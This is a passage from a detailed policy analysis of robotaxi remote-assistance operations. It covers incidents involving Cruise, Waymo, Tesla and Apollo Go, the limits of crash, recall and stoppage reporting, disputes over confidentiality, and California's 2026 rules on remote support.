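The most useful protection is probably a car's ability to get out of traffic by itself, because it helps whichever part of the link has failed. GM and Cruise told NHTSA that a vehicle that lost its connection would keep driving up to a set threshold, which the public version of their answer omits. They made an exception for a vehicle with "a need for a Customer Support or Remote Assistance call". San Francisco rightly drew attention to this exception, because it is likely to apply when the connection is worst.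 Crowds and power cuts can overload or disable mobile networks, and they also create the confusing scenes in which cars ask for help.

The evidence from outages is mixed. Testo said Cruise's cars moved over in May 2022, but six weeks later Cruise cars blocked two lanes of Gough Street for about two hours. Cruise still maintained in August 2023 that its cars would try to pull off the road after a network failure and could operate without remote advisors. Waymo makes a similar claim, but the December 2025 blackout was not a good test of it because the stated problem was overload.

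In Wuhan, leaving the lane would have meant driving to the next exit. At 60 km/h, reaching an exit 3 kilometers away takes three minutes. The ADS had already been driving on that road without a person at the wheel, so it should have been able to do this unless the fault had also disabled something it needed to drive, such as its map.

Driving for much longer without contact is a worse option because staff can't tell the car to stay away from a fire or hear a passenger who needs an ambulance. A disconnected car should therefore have enough time to find a proper place to stop, but should not continue its trips indefinitely. Even then, parking could be difficult if a server failure sent 60 cars looking for spaces at once in a crowded part of the city.

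When a car gets stuck, someone at the scene needs to be able to move it without waiting for the network. The officer near the festival in 2023 managed to move only one car. GM and Cruise's planned Origin would have made this harder, as San Francisco warned NHTSA, because it had no human controls for an officer or retrieval crew to use.

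## Emergency scenes and closed freeways

Remote staff can be unable to help a car even when their connection to it works. Sometimes the car needs a driver and staff cannot drive it remotely. Sometimes it moves before requesting guidance. Near an emergency scene, even a few seconds without help can matter a great deal. On a freeway, a car may enter a closed lane without signaling any uncertainty, so staff receive no request for guidance.

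### A blocked ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday morning at the start of March 2026, an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin reached a Waymo car stopped sideways in the road. The car had got stuck during a U-turn while picking up a passenger nearby. Axios describes what happened next, based on a bystander's video.

A woman pleaded with the car to go, and a man suggested that they get into it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's specialists. The handover and the drive to a parking garage took about 90 more seconds.

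Those steps add up to about two minutes, roughly the length of the video. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, so the car may have been stuck for up to a minute before the filming began. The ambulance looked for another route instead of waiting for the road to clear. Police say the blockage had no serious consequences, but nobody has published how much time the ambulance lost.

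Waymo's remote staff became involved when the officer contacted them to have the car handed over. It isn't known what they were doing before that. The car may have requested guidance as soon as the U-turn went wrong, and an agent may have been working on an answer or have sent one that the ADS couldn't use. Axios describes the car as trying to do two conflicting things at once, which leaves open whether it requested guidance at all. Nothing on record shows that remote staff gave a late or wrong answer, though it's possible.

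Waymo's staff could not steer the car, and their tool for moving a car slowly onto a shoulder is not meant for finishing a turn or backing out of one. Tesla's rules would let an operator steer a car out of such a position. Of the known incidents, this one is probably the best argument for remote driving, although the operator would have had to steer with bystanders close to the car.

Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure". Lohr said an automated driving system that can't handle lights and sirens in a crisis should stay out of service until the company proves it can. The main failure was in the driving, since no remote worker is known to have put the car across the road.

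The handover was also slow, even though the officer knew the procedure and Waymo responded quickly. A spokesperson for a local ambulance service said its crews are trained to deal with driverless cars that stop responding. That training evidently helps, but only once a trained person reaches the car.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

The most serious crash in which remote staff were connected to the car happened at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

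Most of the evidence comes from two investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
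| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff have video and sound from the car |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a wheel fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent found that the ADS had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's software responded to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the ADS searched for a place to stop.

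The woman's legs held the car back, so one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The automated driving system (ADS) treated this as a fault and stopped the car after 20 feet. Otherwise, the car could have driven on for up to 100 feet.

### What Cruise's remote staff saw

Cruise's agents worked in a control room in Arizona. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them on October 10 and 12, and the notes are the closest thing to a firsthand record. One agent remembered seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. Another remembered that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

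Cruise gave regulators a matching account at an October 16 meeting with the DMV. According to Cruise's notes, the company confirmed that remote assistance was connected while the car moved forward. It also said that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave it no input until after its final stop.

Two internal messages, transcribed in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, appear to conflict on when the car moved. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, looked at the remote assistance (RA) data in the night after the crash and wrote that the car had driven forward during the first remote session. The chief operating officer, Gil West, then told other executives that the car had moved "before RA connection".

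Wood's message deserves more weight because Wood had seen the data, while West was passing on what someone had reported at a meeting. Both may be partly right, since the car moved for about seven seconds and could easily have started before the agents connected and still been moving afterward.

It is less clear whether the agents understood that a person was under the car. The first video the car sent them lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second version, which arrived three minutes later, also left out the dragging. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but it isn't clear that any agent had access to that view.

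The interview notes don't quite support Koopman's claim that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. One agent saw a pedestrian on the hood and another saw the car pulling over, but neither is on record as saying she was underneath it. Somebody in the room could have inferred from the two observations that the car had dragged her, but Quinn Emanuel found no Cruise employee who said they had understood this that night.

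The question will probably stay open because Quinn Emanuel learned of the two agents only after Cruise had laid them off, and then one declined an interview and the other didn't reply. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to* (Mathews, 2024) quotes another agent working that evening as saying that nobody at Cruise had ever asked about it.

### Could an agent have stopped the car?

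Cruise's remote agents were not yet watching the car when the dragging began, 1.83 seconds after the impact. According to Exponent, a driver typically takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so even an agent watching live with no connection delay would have been too slow to prevent the dragging from starting.

Remote agents might have stopped the car sooner. An agent who connected at five seconds and took two or three more to react would have sent a stop command at seven or eight seconds, when the ADS was already bringing the car to a halt. An agent who connected at two seconds could have stopped it about a second before the ADS did. This assumes Cruise's system let agents halt a moving car at once, which is also unclear.

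The agents could have made a bigger difference if the wheel had not slipped. At its top speed of 7.7 mph, the car would have needed about seven more seconds to cover the rest of the 100 feet, enough time for an attentive person to act.

A passage in Quinn Emanuel's report could be read as giving remote staff a larger role. It describes an explanation Wood prepared for regulators, in which remote assistance had characterized the crash as a "minor collision" and the car pulled over by design. If an agent had characterized the crash this way before the car moved, remote guidance would have contributed directly to the dragging.

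The timing rules that out, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. In Luu's transcription of the notes behind the passage, Wood said "Detected as a minor collision" and did not mention remote staff. Wood was most likely talking about the software.

The evidence therefore does not show that the remote staff contributed to the dragging. The more serious criticism is that the car moved again before they could prevent it. Koopman argues that the ADS should have needed at least an agent's approval before moving again, since it had just hit something it presumed might be a person. An agent who had seen someone land on the hood would surely have wanted to know where she was before letting the car move.

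A car that waits for remote guidance after every bump blocks its lane until somebody answers. Koopman can imagine that Cruise chose to clear the lane quickly because it had been criticized for blocking traffic. On an ordinary evening the wait would last seconds, and checking under the car seems worth that delay. During a blackout the wait could be far longer, but a car that has just hit a person should stay put even then.

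According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall for 950 vehicles on November 7, 2023, to update their software, and said an updated car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. Cruise had already taken its driverless cars off the road, so the update was not immediately tested in traffic.

### Who called 911

Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractor called the city's emergency dispatchers after the car stopped. A bystander's call reached them at 9:31 p.m., about two minutes after the crash. When emergency crews arrived, they spoke to the remote agents through the car and asked them to keep it in place. It stayed there while firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools.

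Because the bystander was quick, the missing call may have caused little delay. But on an emptier street, a remote agent with a live view might be the only person able to report the crash. Koopman recommends that remote staff alert emergency services whenever they have reason to believe a crash has injured someone, which seems hard to argue against.

The agents' information also spread slowly within the company. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor and raised it to the highest level at 11:31 p.m. Wood worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Cruise employees then failed to point this out in their first meetings with regulators, and on October 24 the DMV suspended the company's driverless permit.

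### Santa Monica, January 2026

A later Waymo crash went much better on both counts. On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph through a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a line of waiting vehicles and ran into the road from between two of them. The Waymo braked but hit her.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the student fell, then walked to the curb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911. The agent later gave the car directions to the curb north of the crash site, where it stayed until police arrived. The student reported minor injuries.

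An agent made the call that Cruise's agents apparently did not, and the car moved to the curb with a person's guidance. The comparison is limited because the girl had walked away from the car, so nobody was at risk underneath it and the agent had a much simpler scene to judge. The NTSB has also not said how soon the agent called 911, or whether the ADS would have stayed still if no agent had answered.

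Its investigation continues, and the account is preliminary. The account contains no evidence that remote assistance contributed to the collision itself. The remote agent appears in it only after the impact, and the car had little time to request guidance when a child ran out from between parked vehicles.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's 2026 freeway incidents look different because the cars kept driving. On April 11, one drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it tracked planned closures.

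On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo said in the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on June 17, that the ADS had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car avoiding another vehicle may treat a gap between two cones as an escape route. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS.

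Waymo began updating the cars' software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one.

### "More Remote Assistance capability"

In June, Waymo described the nonsoftware part of its remedy only as "additional operational protocols". In the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) of July 2, Waymo wrote that it had improved its identification of planned closures and made changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

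This suggests that before the summer of 2026, Waymo's agents could do less for a car in a closed freeway lane than the company later thought they should. Waymo has not explained what they lacked. They may have been unable to tell a car at freeway speed to slow down or stop, or to guide it back out through the cones, or the car may not have alerted them. The word "enable" sounds more like a new function than extra staff, but a single word is weak evidence.

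Adding a tool for remote agents does not show that the agents made mistakes. They couldn't have misused a tool they didn't have, and a company may add one as a precaution even if no earlier incident depended on it. Waymo also did not report that any of the 13 cars had asked for help, or that an agent had given one of them a wrong answer.

The causes that Waymo did report make a request for remote guidance unlikely before the car entered the lane. If the ADS doesn't recognize a closure, it won't request guidance, a danger Koopman has warned of. If it detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else, there is no time to request guidance. At 60 mph, a car would travel 440 feet before even a five-second response arrived.

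The new capability applies only once the car is inside the zone. It could be valuable there because the people most at risk are workers farther along the road. An agent who sees barrels and excavators ahead could help stop the car before it reaches the workers.

It is harder to explain why so many cars made the same error on the same day. If the seven cars in the Bay Area arrived some minutes apart, staff who noticed the first might have been able to keep the others off that stretch. Waymo has not published the times or said when its remote staff first knew. Its Field Safety Committee met the next day in both April and May, but that was too late for the cars already on the road. This possible lapse would be a failure to monitor the fleet rather than a bad answer to a request. The available evidence does not show that remote staff contributed to the 13 incursions.

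### The incursions continue

The problem continued after the June remedy. Using a later recall report, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents from October 1 to November 6, 2026. They involved fifth-generation cars and the newer sixth generation, which the June recall had not covered. On November 6, Waymo released software meant to reduce how often its cars encountered closed freeway lanes. Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later.

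California's DMV also cited three Waymo cars that entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These may well be the same three cars, but the reported dates conflict. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts the Burlingame incident on November 5, before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, puts it "last week", which would be after the update.

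If the three cars entered the closure on November 5, they were running software that Waymo was about to replace. If they entered a few days later, the replacement may already have failed, unless they had not yet received it.

It is equally unclear whether the extra remote assistance helped. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on US 101, but that could have been because agents stopped the cars quickly or because the cars drove through without meeting anyone. Figures for how far each car went, and whether an agent intervened, would help settle the question.

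### A police traffic break on Interstate 280

The other incident the DMV cited involved a moving roadblock, called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that highway patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

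On November 6 (the date Potter gives), a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol cars during one of these maneuvers. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and a video of the incident spread widely.

The summer's recall remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so a traffic break on an open freeway would not necessarily have triggered that response.

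Nobody has reported that the car requested guidance. It kept trying to pass the patrol cars, so it seems more likely to have failed to recognize the maneuver than to have been waiting for advice. An agent with a clear view of the patrol cars' lights would probably have recognized that something unusual was happening, though an agent in another country might not have known what a traffic break is. Hogan, who moved to California as an adult driver, also found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

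### California's restriction and the November recalls

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11 and made the order public on November 17. It called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED that the restrictions and corrective measures after the May 18 incidents had not stopped them.

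Waymo stressed that there were no injuries or collisions, and according to Potter it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 13 incursions in the spring and a similar number in the fall. The fall count is 11 if the recall report already includes the Burlingame cars, and about 13 if it does not. The lack of injuries is reassuring, but so far it has depended partly on where the workers happened to be.

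The company also suspended driverless freeway trips outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist can act within a second or two, which a remote agent can't do.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that Rivers describes as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

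Wilkins quotes the defect in the freeway recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This again puts the fault in the ADS, and Wilkins does not mention any role for remote staff.

Remote guidance could have contributed to the incidents behind the hand-signal recall. A car that stops for an officer and then sets off too early makes much the same mistake as the car in Austin that passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A car unsure about an officer's gesture could plausibly send an agent a similar question. But the ADS could also make this mistake alone, for example if it lost sight of the officer. No agent's answer is on record in these incidents, so a remote contribution has not been shown.

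Hale (2026) reported on November 28, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, that Waymo did not yet have a final remedy for the freeway defect and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Before the cars can return to freeways in California, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for its decision.

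## What company disclosures and regulator filings show about causes

In its recall reports, Waymo blamed its software for the freeway incidents and attributed no error to a remote agent. The agents may have played no part, but Waymo also may not have been required to report what they did. Robotaxi companies report incidents through several channels, which are mostly meant to count crashes, find defective equipment or protect passengers. A remote agent's late or wrong answer can go unreported in all of them.

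### Crash reports

The Standing General Order has the widest reach. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to the hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag deploys or a vehicle needs a tow. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Less damage is enough if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

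Under this order, a crash requires a physical impact. Holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes or driving past a loading school bus does not count as a crash, so the order did not require Waymo to report either the worst known delay of the San Francisco blackout or the wrong answer in Austin. NHTSA can open a defect investigation into incidents without a crash, as it did for the school bus incidents, but it has to learn of them some other way.

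The order can still apply when a stalled robotaxi contributes to someone else's crash. For example, if a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a parked van, the robotaxi company may have to report the crash.

NHTSA's report form has a field for the type of driver or operator, which can show that a remote operator was driving. But Tesla entered "None" for a crash in which, according to its own narrative, a teleoperator was driving. Even a correct entry wouldn't reveal bad advice from a remote agent, because an agent who answers a question isn't operating the car. That information could appear only in the narrative, which is one of three fields that companies may ask the agency to keep confidential.

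The 30-second limit may also exclude some crashes that happen during remote driving. If the ADS counts as off once a teleoperator takes over, the order does not cover a crash more than 30 seconds later, by which time the car could have travelled 440 feet at Tesla's cap of 10 mph. Tesla has recorded the ADS as engaged in its remote-driving crashes, so it may not interpret the rule this way, but NHTSA's definition of "engaged" does not mention remote driving.

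Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often crash narratives mention remote assistance. Motorhead searched the Waymo and Zoox reports for remote operators who were driving, not for remote advice. A search for advice would be worth doing, but it would mainly measure how often companies choose to mention it, because the order does not require them to state whether a car had an open request for assistance when it crashed.

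CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two of the crash forms that California's DMV collects. Companies testing vehicles had to file a detailed form, with a narrative, for any collision that caused damage or injury. The general form, which also applied to companies in full commercial deployment, covered collisions with an injury, a death or more than $1,000 in damage, and had no detailed narrative. The DMV could therefore receive less detail about a crash once a company moved beyond testing.

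The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies in its deployment program to submit unredacted copies of their federal reports on crashes during passenger service, so its staff can read narratives that the public can't. This requirement did not cover Tesla's remote-driving crashes, which happened in Texas.

### A blank field in the recall reports

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in its December 2025 Part 573 report on school buses. It gave its explanation, entirely in terms of software, in the description of the defect and the chronology.

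The field is also blank in the amended construction-zone report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA in July 2026. In the chronology, Waymo wrote that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the "root causes". Waymo's description of the defect joins two possible software failures with "and/or". Waymo had therefore not publicly attributed all the incidents to one cause, even after it had updated every car.

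The blank fields probably don't mean much, since Waymo left others empty too and its account of the school bus defect is fairly detailed. The larger limitation is that a recall concerns a defective product. In both reports the product is Waymo's fifth-generation ADS and the remedy type is "Software". Such a report isn't a natural place to record an agent misreading a camera image or a shortage of agents on a busy evening. Remote assistance appears only once in the two reports, among the changes Waymo made after the freeway incidents.

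In its investigation of the Austin incident, the NTSB published the car's question, the remote agent's answer and the city where the agent worked. No routine report would have required all three. But the NTSB investigates few incidents, and its findings take time. Most of the other known school bus passings in Austin have no comparable public account, so nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can tell whether an agent answered a question in those cases too.

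### How California counts stoppages

The CPUC's stoppage data are the main routine source on cars that get stuck without crashing. The commission began work on the reporting rules in 2023, after robotaxis had blocked traffic, transit vehicles and emergency crews. Its staff wanted a report, including a narrative, each time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stoppages in which someone had to retrieve the car. San Francisco suggested that a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls were harmless.

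The CPUC chose something in between. A stop counts if the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, including remote assistance, and the stop lasts at least 30 seconds. Companies report totals and averages for these stops, and details of each stop of two minutes or more. The details include the location, how the stop ended, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a transit vehicle or an emergency crew.

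If a crew has to go to the car, the company must report when it sent the crew and when the crew arrived. The CPUC's minimum list of fields has no equivalent for remote help, such as when the car requested it and when the agent answered. The list also has no field for the cause of the stop and no narrative, although the CPUC said it wanted to monitor causes. CPUC staff can add fields later.

As a result, very different failures can look the same in the data. A ten-minute stop could mean that no agent answered, or that an agent answered at once and the ADS rejected the advice. A wrong answer that sends a car into danger would look better than either, because the car resumes driving after remote guidance.

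The timing rule counts a stoppage from when the car first stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason. If a car waits 90 seconds at a red light and then another 35 for an agent, it has been stationary for 125 seconds. That is long enough for an individual report, although the agent caused only 35 seconds of the delay.

### Did the car need the help?

Waymo objected to the metric before the CPUC adopted it. In its January 2026 filing, the company repeated that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received.

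It can be hard to tell whether remote guidance changed what a car did. For example, a car stopped behind a delivery truck might request guidance on whether to go around, and the agent might reply just as the truck pulls away. The car received help, but it would have moved anyway. Such cases may be common, since Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) resolves most of its requests before an agent replies. Classifying them requires judging what the car would have done without the reply.

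The CPUC tried to keep ordinary waits out of the data with a definition that excludes stopping at a traffic light or yielding to another road user. But Waymo said its blackout total might include cars yielding behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo either counted some stops that the commission meant to exclude or could not reliably separate them from the others.

Zoox's stoppage figures should also be read with caution, because they don't show how often a car needed remote help. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a tracker of the CPUC files, lists 935 stoppage incidents and 50,433 trip records for Zoox's driverless test service from April to June 2026, or about one stoppage for every 54 trip records. For Zoox cars with a safety driver aboard, it lists 671 stoppages and 771 trip records. That is a far higher rate, but the two groups of cars may do very different work, and a trip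 record can be for a ride that never took place.

Waymo is right that the metric does not cleanly measure need. But measuring how late an answer was requires only the times of the request and the answer and whether the car was standing still in between, not a judgment about whether it needed help. Waymo presumably has these data, since it publishes an average response time and could tell the CPUC that responses on December 20 took longer than usual. The commission also used a simpler count for the first three months of 2025, when companies in its deployment program had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. That count avoids the argument about need but includes more traffic jams.

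### A trade secret for three weeks

The public almost did not learn how many Waymo cars stopped during the blackout. At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason asked whether Waymo considered the number confidential. CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records that Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, called it a trade secret. He argued that a competitor could combine the number with a map of the dark traffic lights to learn how intensively Waymo used its fleet.

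Mason asked whether Waymo's claim applied even to a number alone, such as 75 vehicles, and Stoddard said it did. Mason pointed out that the commission had not ruled on the claim. Stoddard also said he did not have the specific number of stoppages available that day, and that Waymo had already given preliminary information to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence.

Others at the conference objected. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance argued that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency outweighs any claim to secrecy. Cindy Reyes, who spoke for several union locals, said ride-hailing companies had used similar claims to delay the release of data.

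CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026), issued three days later, confirmed January 30 as the deadline for written answers. On that day Waymo disclosed the total, 1,593 stops. It said the disclosure was voluntary and did not waive its claims over the same kind of data elsewhere.

Waymo also disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area. That figure reveals more about how Waymo uses its fleet than the number of stops does, so the earlier argument for withholding the total number of stops looks weak. Waymo did withhold the map and hourly figures that would allow a detailed analysis.

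The judge had also asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action. Waymo said when it acted, but not how long the cars stood still. SFCTA reports that at the city supervisors' hearing on March 2, Waymo's representatives again declined to provide durations. They also would not give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when Waymo would have more capacity to respond.

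Waymo's refusal to give a ratio of agents to vehicles is puzzling, because it had disclosed the previous month that it had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles. It may have wanted to withhold a local figure or the staffing on the night of the blackout. Those numbers would be more useful than a national average for understanding what went wrong.

Without the company's data, San Francisco had to reconstruct the evening from complaints and staff reports. SFMTA identified 42 incidents: 32 through 311, the city's nonemergency line, seven through 911, and three each through fire department leaders and transit operators. These add up to 45, so some incidents were probably reported through more than one source. About a quarter of the reports mention several robotaxis. Such records can show that a car was in the way, but not whether it was waiting for a remote agent, because a caller on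 the sidewalk wouldn't know.

The city wants the number, duration and location of stoppages for disaster planning. It could use them, for instance, to check whether a robotaxi depot is too close to an important emergency facility. SFMTA asked the CPUC to reject the industry's claims over stoppage data early on, to avoid a repeat of more than a decade of litigation over ride-hailing data.

CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, a page last updated in August 2026, lists Waymo's confidentiality claims as still under review for every quarter since the spring of 2022. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers matters such as airports and permit reinstatement but not these claims, and the proceeding remains open.

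### Senator Markey's 14 questions

On February 3, 2026, Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote operations. He asked how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take and how the companies protect the connection from hackers. His office sent follow-up questions, and the answers came in through late March.

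None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help its vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this information critical to judging the risks and argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy.

The inquiry was useful because the companies all received similar questions, and it produced staffing and latency information that crash and recall reports don't have to include. But an individual senator can't compel a company to answer, and the report relies on the companies' own descriptions, without an audit of their logs. It is therefore better evidence of what the companies will disclose than of how well their remote operations work.

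The frequency of help requests would also be hard to interpret on its own. One company may count requests about a dirty cabin, while another counts only those about driving. A cautious ADS may request help more often and crash less, and a car that never requests help could be very capable or could be dangerously bad at recognizing situations it can't handle. Better measures of remote support would be the share of requests that leave a car waiting in a traffic lane, how long the slowest 1% of answers take, and how often a later check finds an answer wrong.

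### What secrecy protects

The companies have some good reasons for keeping data private. A competitor could use a detailed record of stops to learn where a fleet operates and how heavily the company uses it. The rate of remote help would give some indication of labor costs and how mature the software is. Waymo and an industry association also told the CPUC that the public could misread data on routine driving. This later happened when 1,593 stops were mistakenly taken to mean more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

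Stricter disclosure rules could result in less information being public. Waymo told the CPUC that it tries to keep its passenger safety plan public, but might have to stop if the commission demanded much more detail about its internal operations. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its software improves. The commission did not ask about a response-time standard for the cars' own requests for remote guidance.

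These reasons justify some secrecy, particularly about current staffing and the movements of individual cars. They are much less convincing as reasons to withhold how long a robotaxi blocked a public street months ago, which any bystander could have timed. The risk that people will misread the data also seems a better reason to publish an explanation with it than to withhold it.

### The incidents compared

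Of the cases in which remote operations are established to have contributed, only Tesla's crashes came to light through routine reports. The others became known through a company statement, leaked messages or a federal investigation. Ranking companies by their number of established cases is therefore risky, because a company that explains its failures will appear to have more of them.

| Incident | How it came to light | Stated cause | Remote contribution |
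|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Chandler, May 2021 | Passenger's video, then company statement | Incorrect guidance at a coned-off lane | Established |
| Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022 | Witnesses, leaked messages and a city filing | Lost contact with a company server | Established |
| Cruise, North Beach, August 2023 | Witnesses and company statements | First a slow connection, later a pedestrian's interference | Inferred |
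| Cruise, pedestrian dragged, October 2023 | Investigations commissioned by Cruise | ADS misclassified the collision | Not shown |
| Waymo, red light in San Francisco, January 2024 | News reports | Remote instruction to proceed | Inferred for the moped rider's fall |
| Tesla, three crashes, July 2025 to May 2026 | Standing General Order reports | Teleoperator hit a fixed object | Established |
| Waymo, other Austin school bus passings, from August 2025 | School bus cameras and a Part 573 report | Software defect in some, none published for the rest | Not shown |
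| Waymo, San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Witnesses, city records and a CPUC filing | Backlog of confirmation requests | Established overall, inferred for individual cars |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, January 12, 2026 | School bus cameras and the NTSB | Wrong answer, accepted by the ADS | Established |
| Waymo, blocked ambulance in Austin, March 2026 | Bystander's video | Car stuck during a U-turn | Not shown |
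| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | Police and passengers | Suspected "system failure" | Inferred |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, April and May 2026 | Part 573 report | ADS failed to recognize construction zones, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both | Not shown |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Later recall report and the California DMV | ADS failed to recognize and avoid closed lanes | Not shown |
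| Waymo, July 4 gridlock, 2026 | Witnesses and company statements | Congestion and empty batteries | At best inferred; not shown for cars with empty batteries |

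## What regulators now require of remote support

California has the most detailed rules on remote support. Its DMV adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, and the main part of a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, took effect on July 1. Together they set a strict deadline for answering police and fire crews but no deadline for responding when a car requests remote help.

Neither the law nor the California DMV's regulations began as a response to the San Francisco blackout. The law was already on the books in January 2025, with a delayed start, according to the text on FindLaw. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that public comment on a revised draft of the regulations closed on December 18, 2025, two days before the blackout. The DMV published one more revision the following January.

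| Requirement in California | Start |
|---|---|
| Training and licenses for remote staff, and a description of how the company staffs remote assistance | On adoption, April 28, 2026 |
| Answering emergency officials within 30 seconds | July 1, 2026 |
| Directing the fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes | July 1, 2026 |
| Police notices for traffic violations | July 1, 2026 |
| Quarterly reports on immobilized commercial vehicles | First full quarter after the rules took effect |

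### Late answers to the cars

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to tell the DMV how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it sets the number of agents available at a given time. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover response times and the average and maximum delay on the communications link. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements to commercial service.

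A company has to describe its response times but doesn't have to meet a limit. Waymo says it matches its remote staffing to demand, yet its agents fell behind in December. The requirement would help if DMV staff used it to ask about the worst evening a company can expect instead of an average one.

A state senate bill, SB 1246, was blunter. One version required at least one remote agent or teleoperator for every three robotaxis at all times, and enough staff to respond immediately to every call, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), two other committees had approved the bill by 8 votes to 3 and 9 to 3 before Appropriations amended it on May 14. The bill had no urgency clause, so if passed it could not take effect before 2027.

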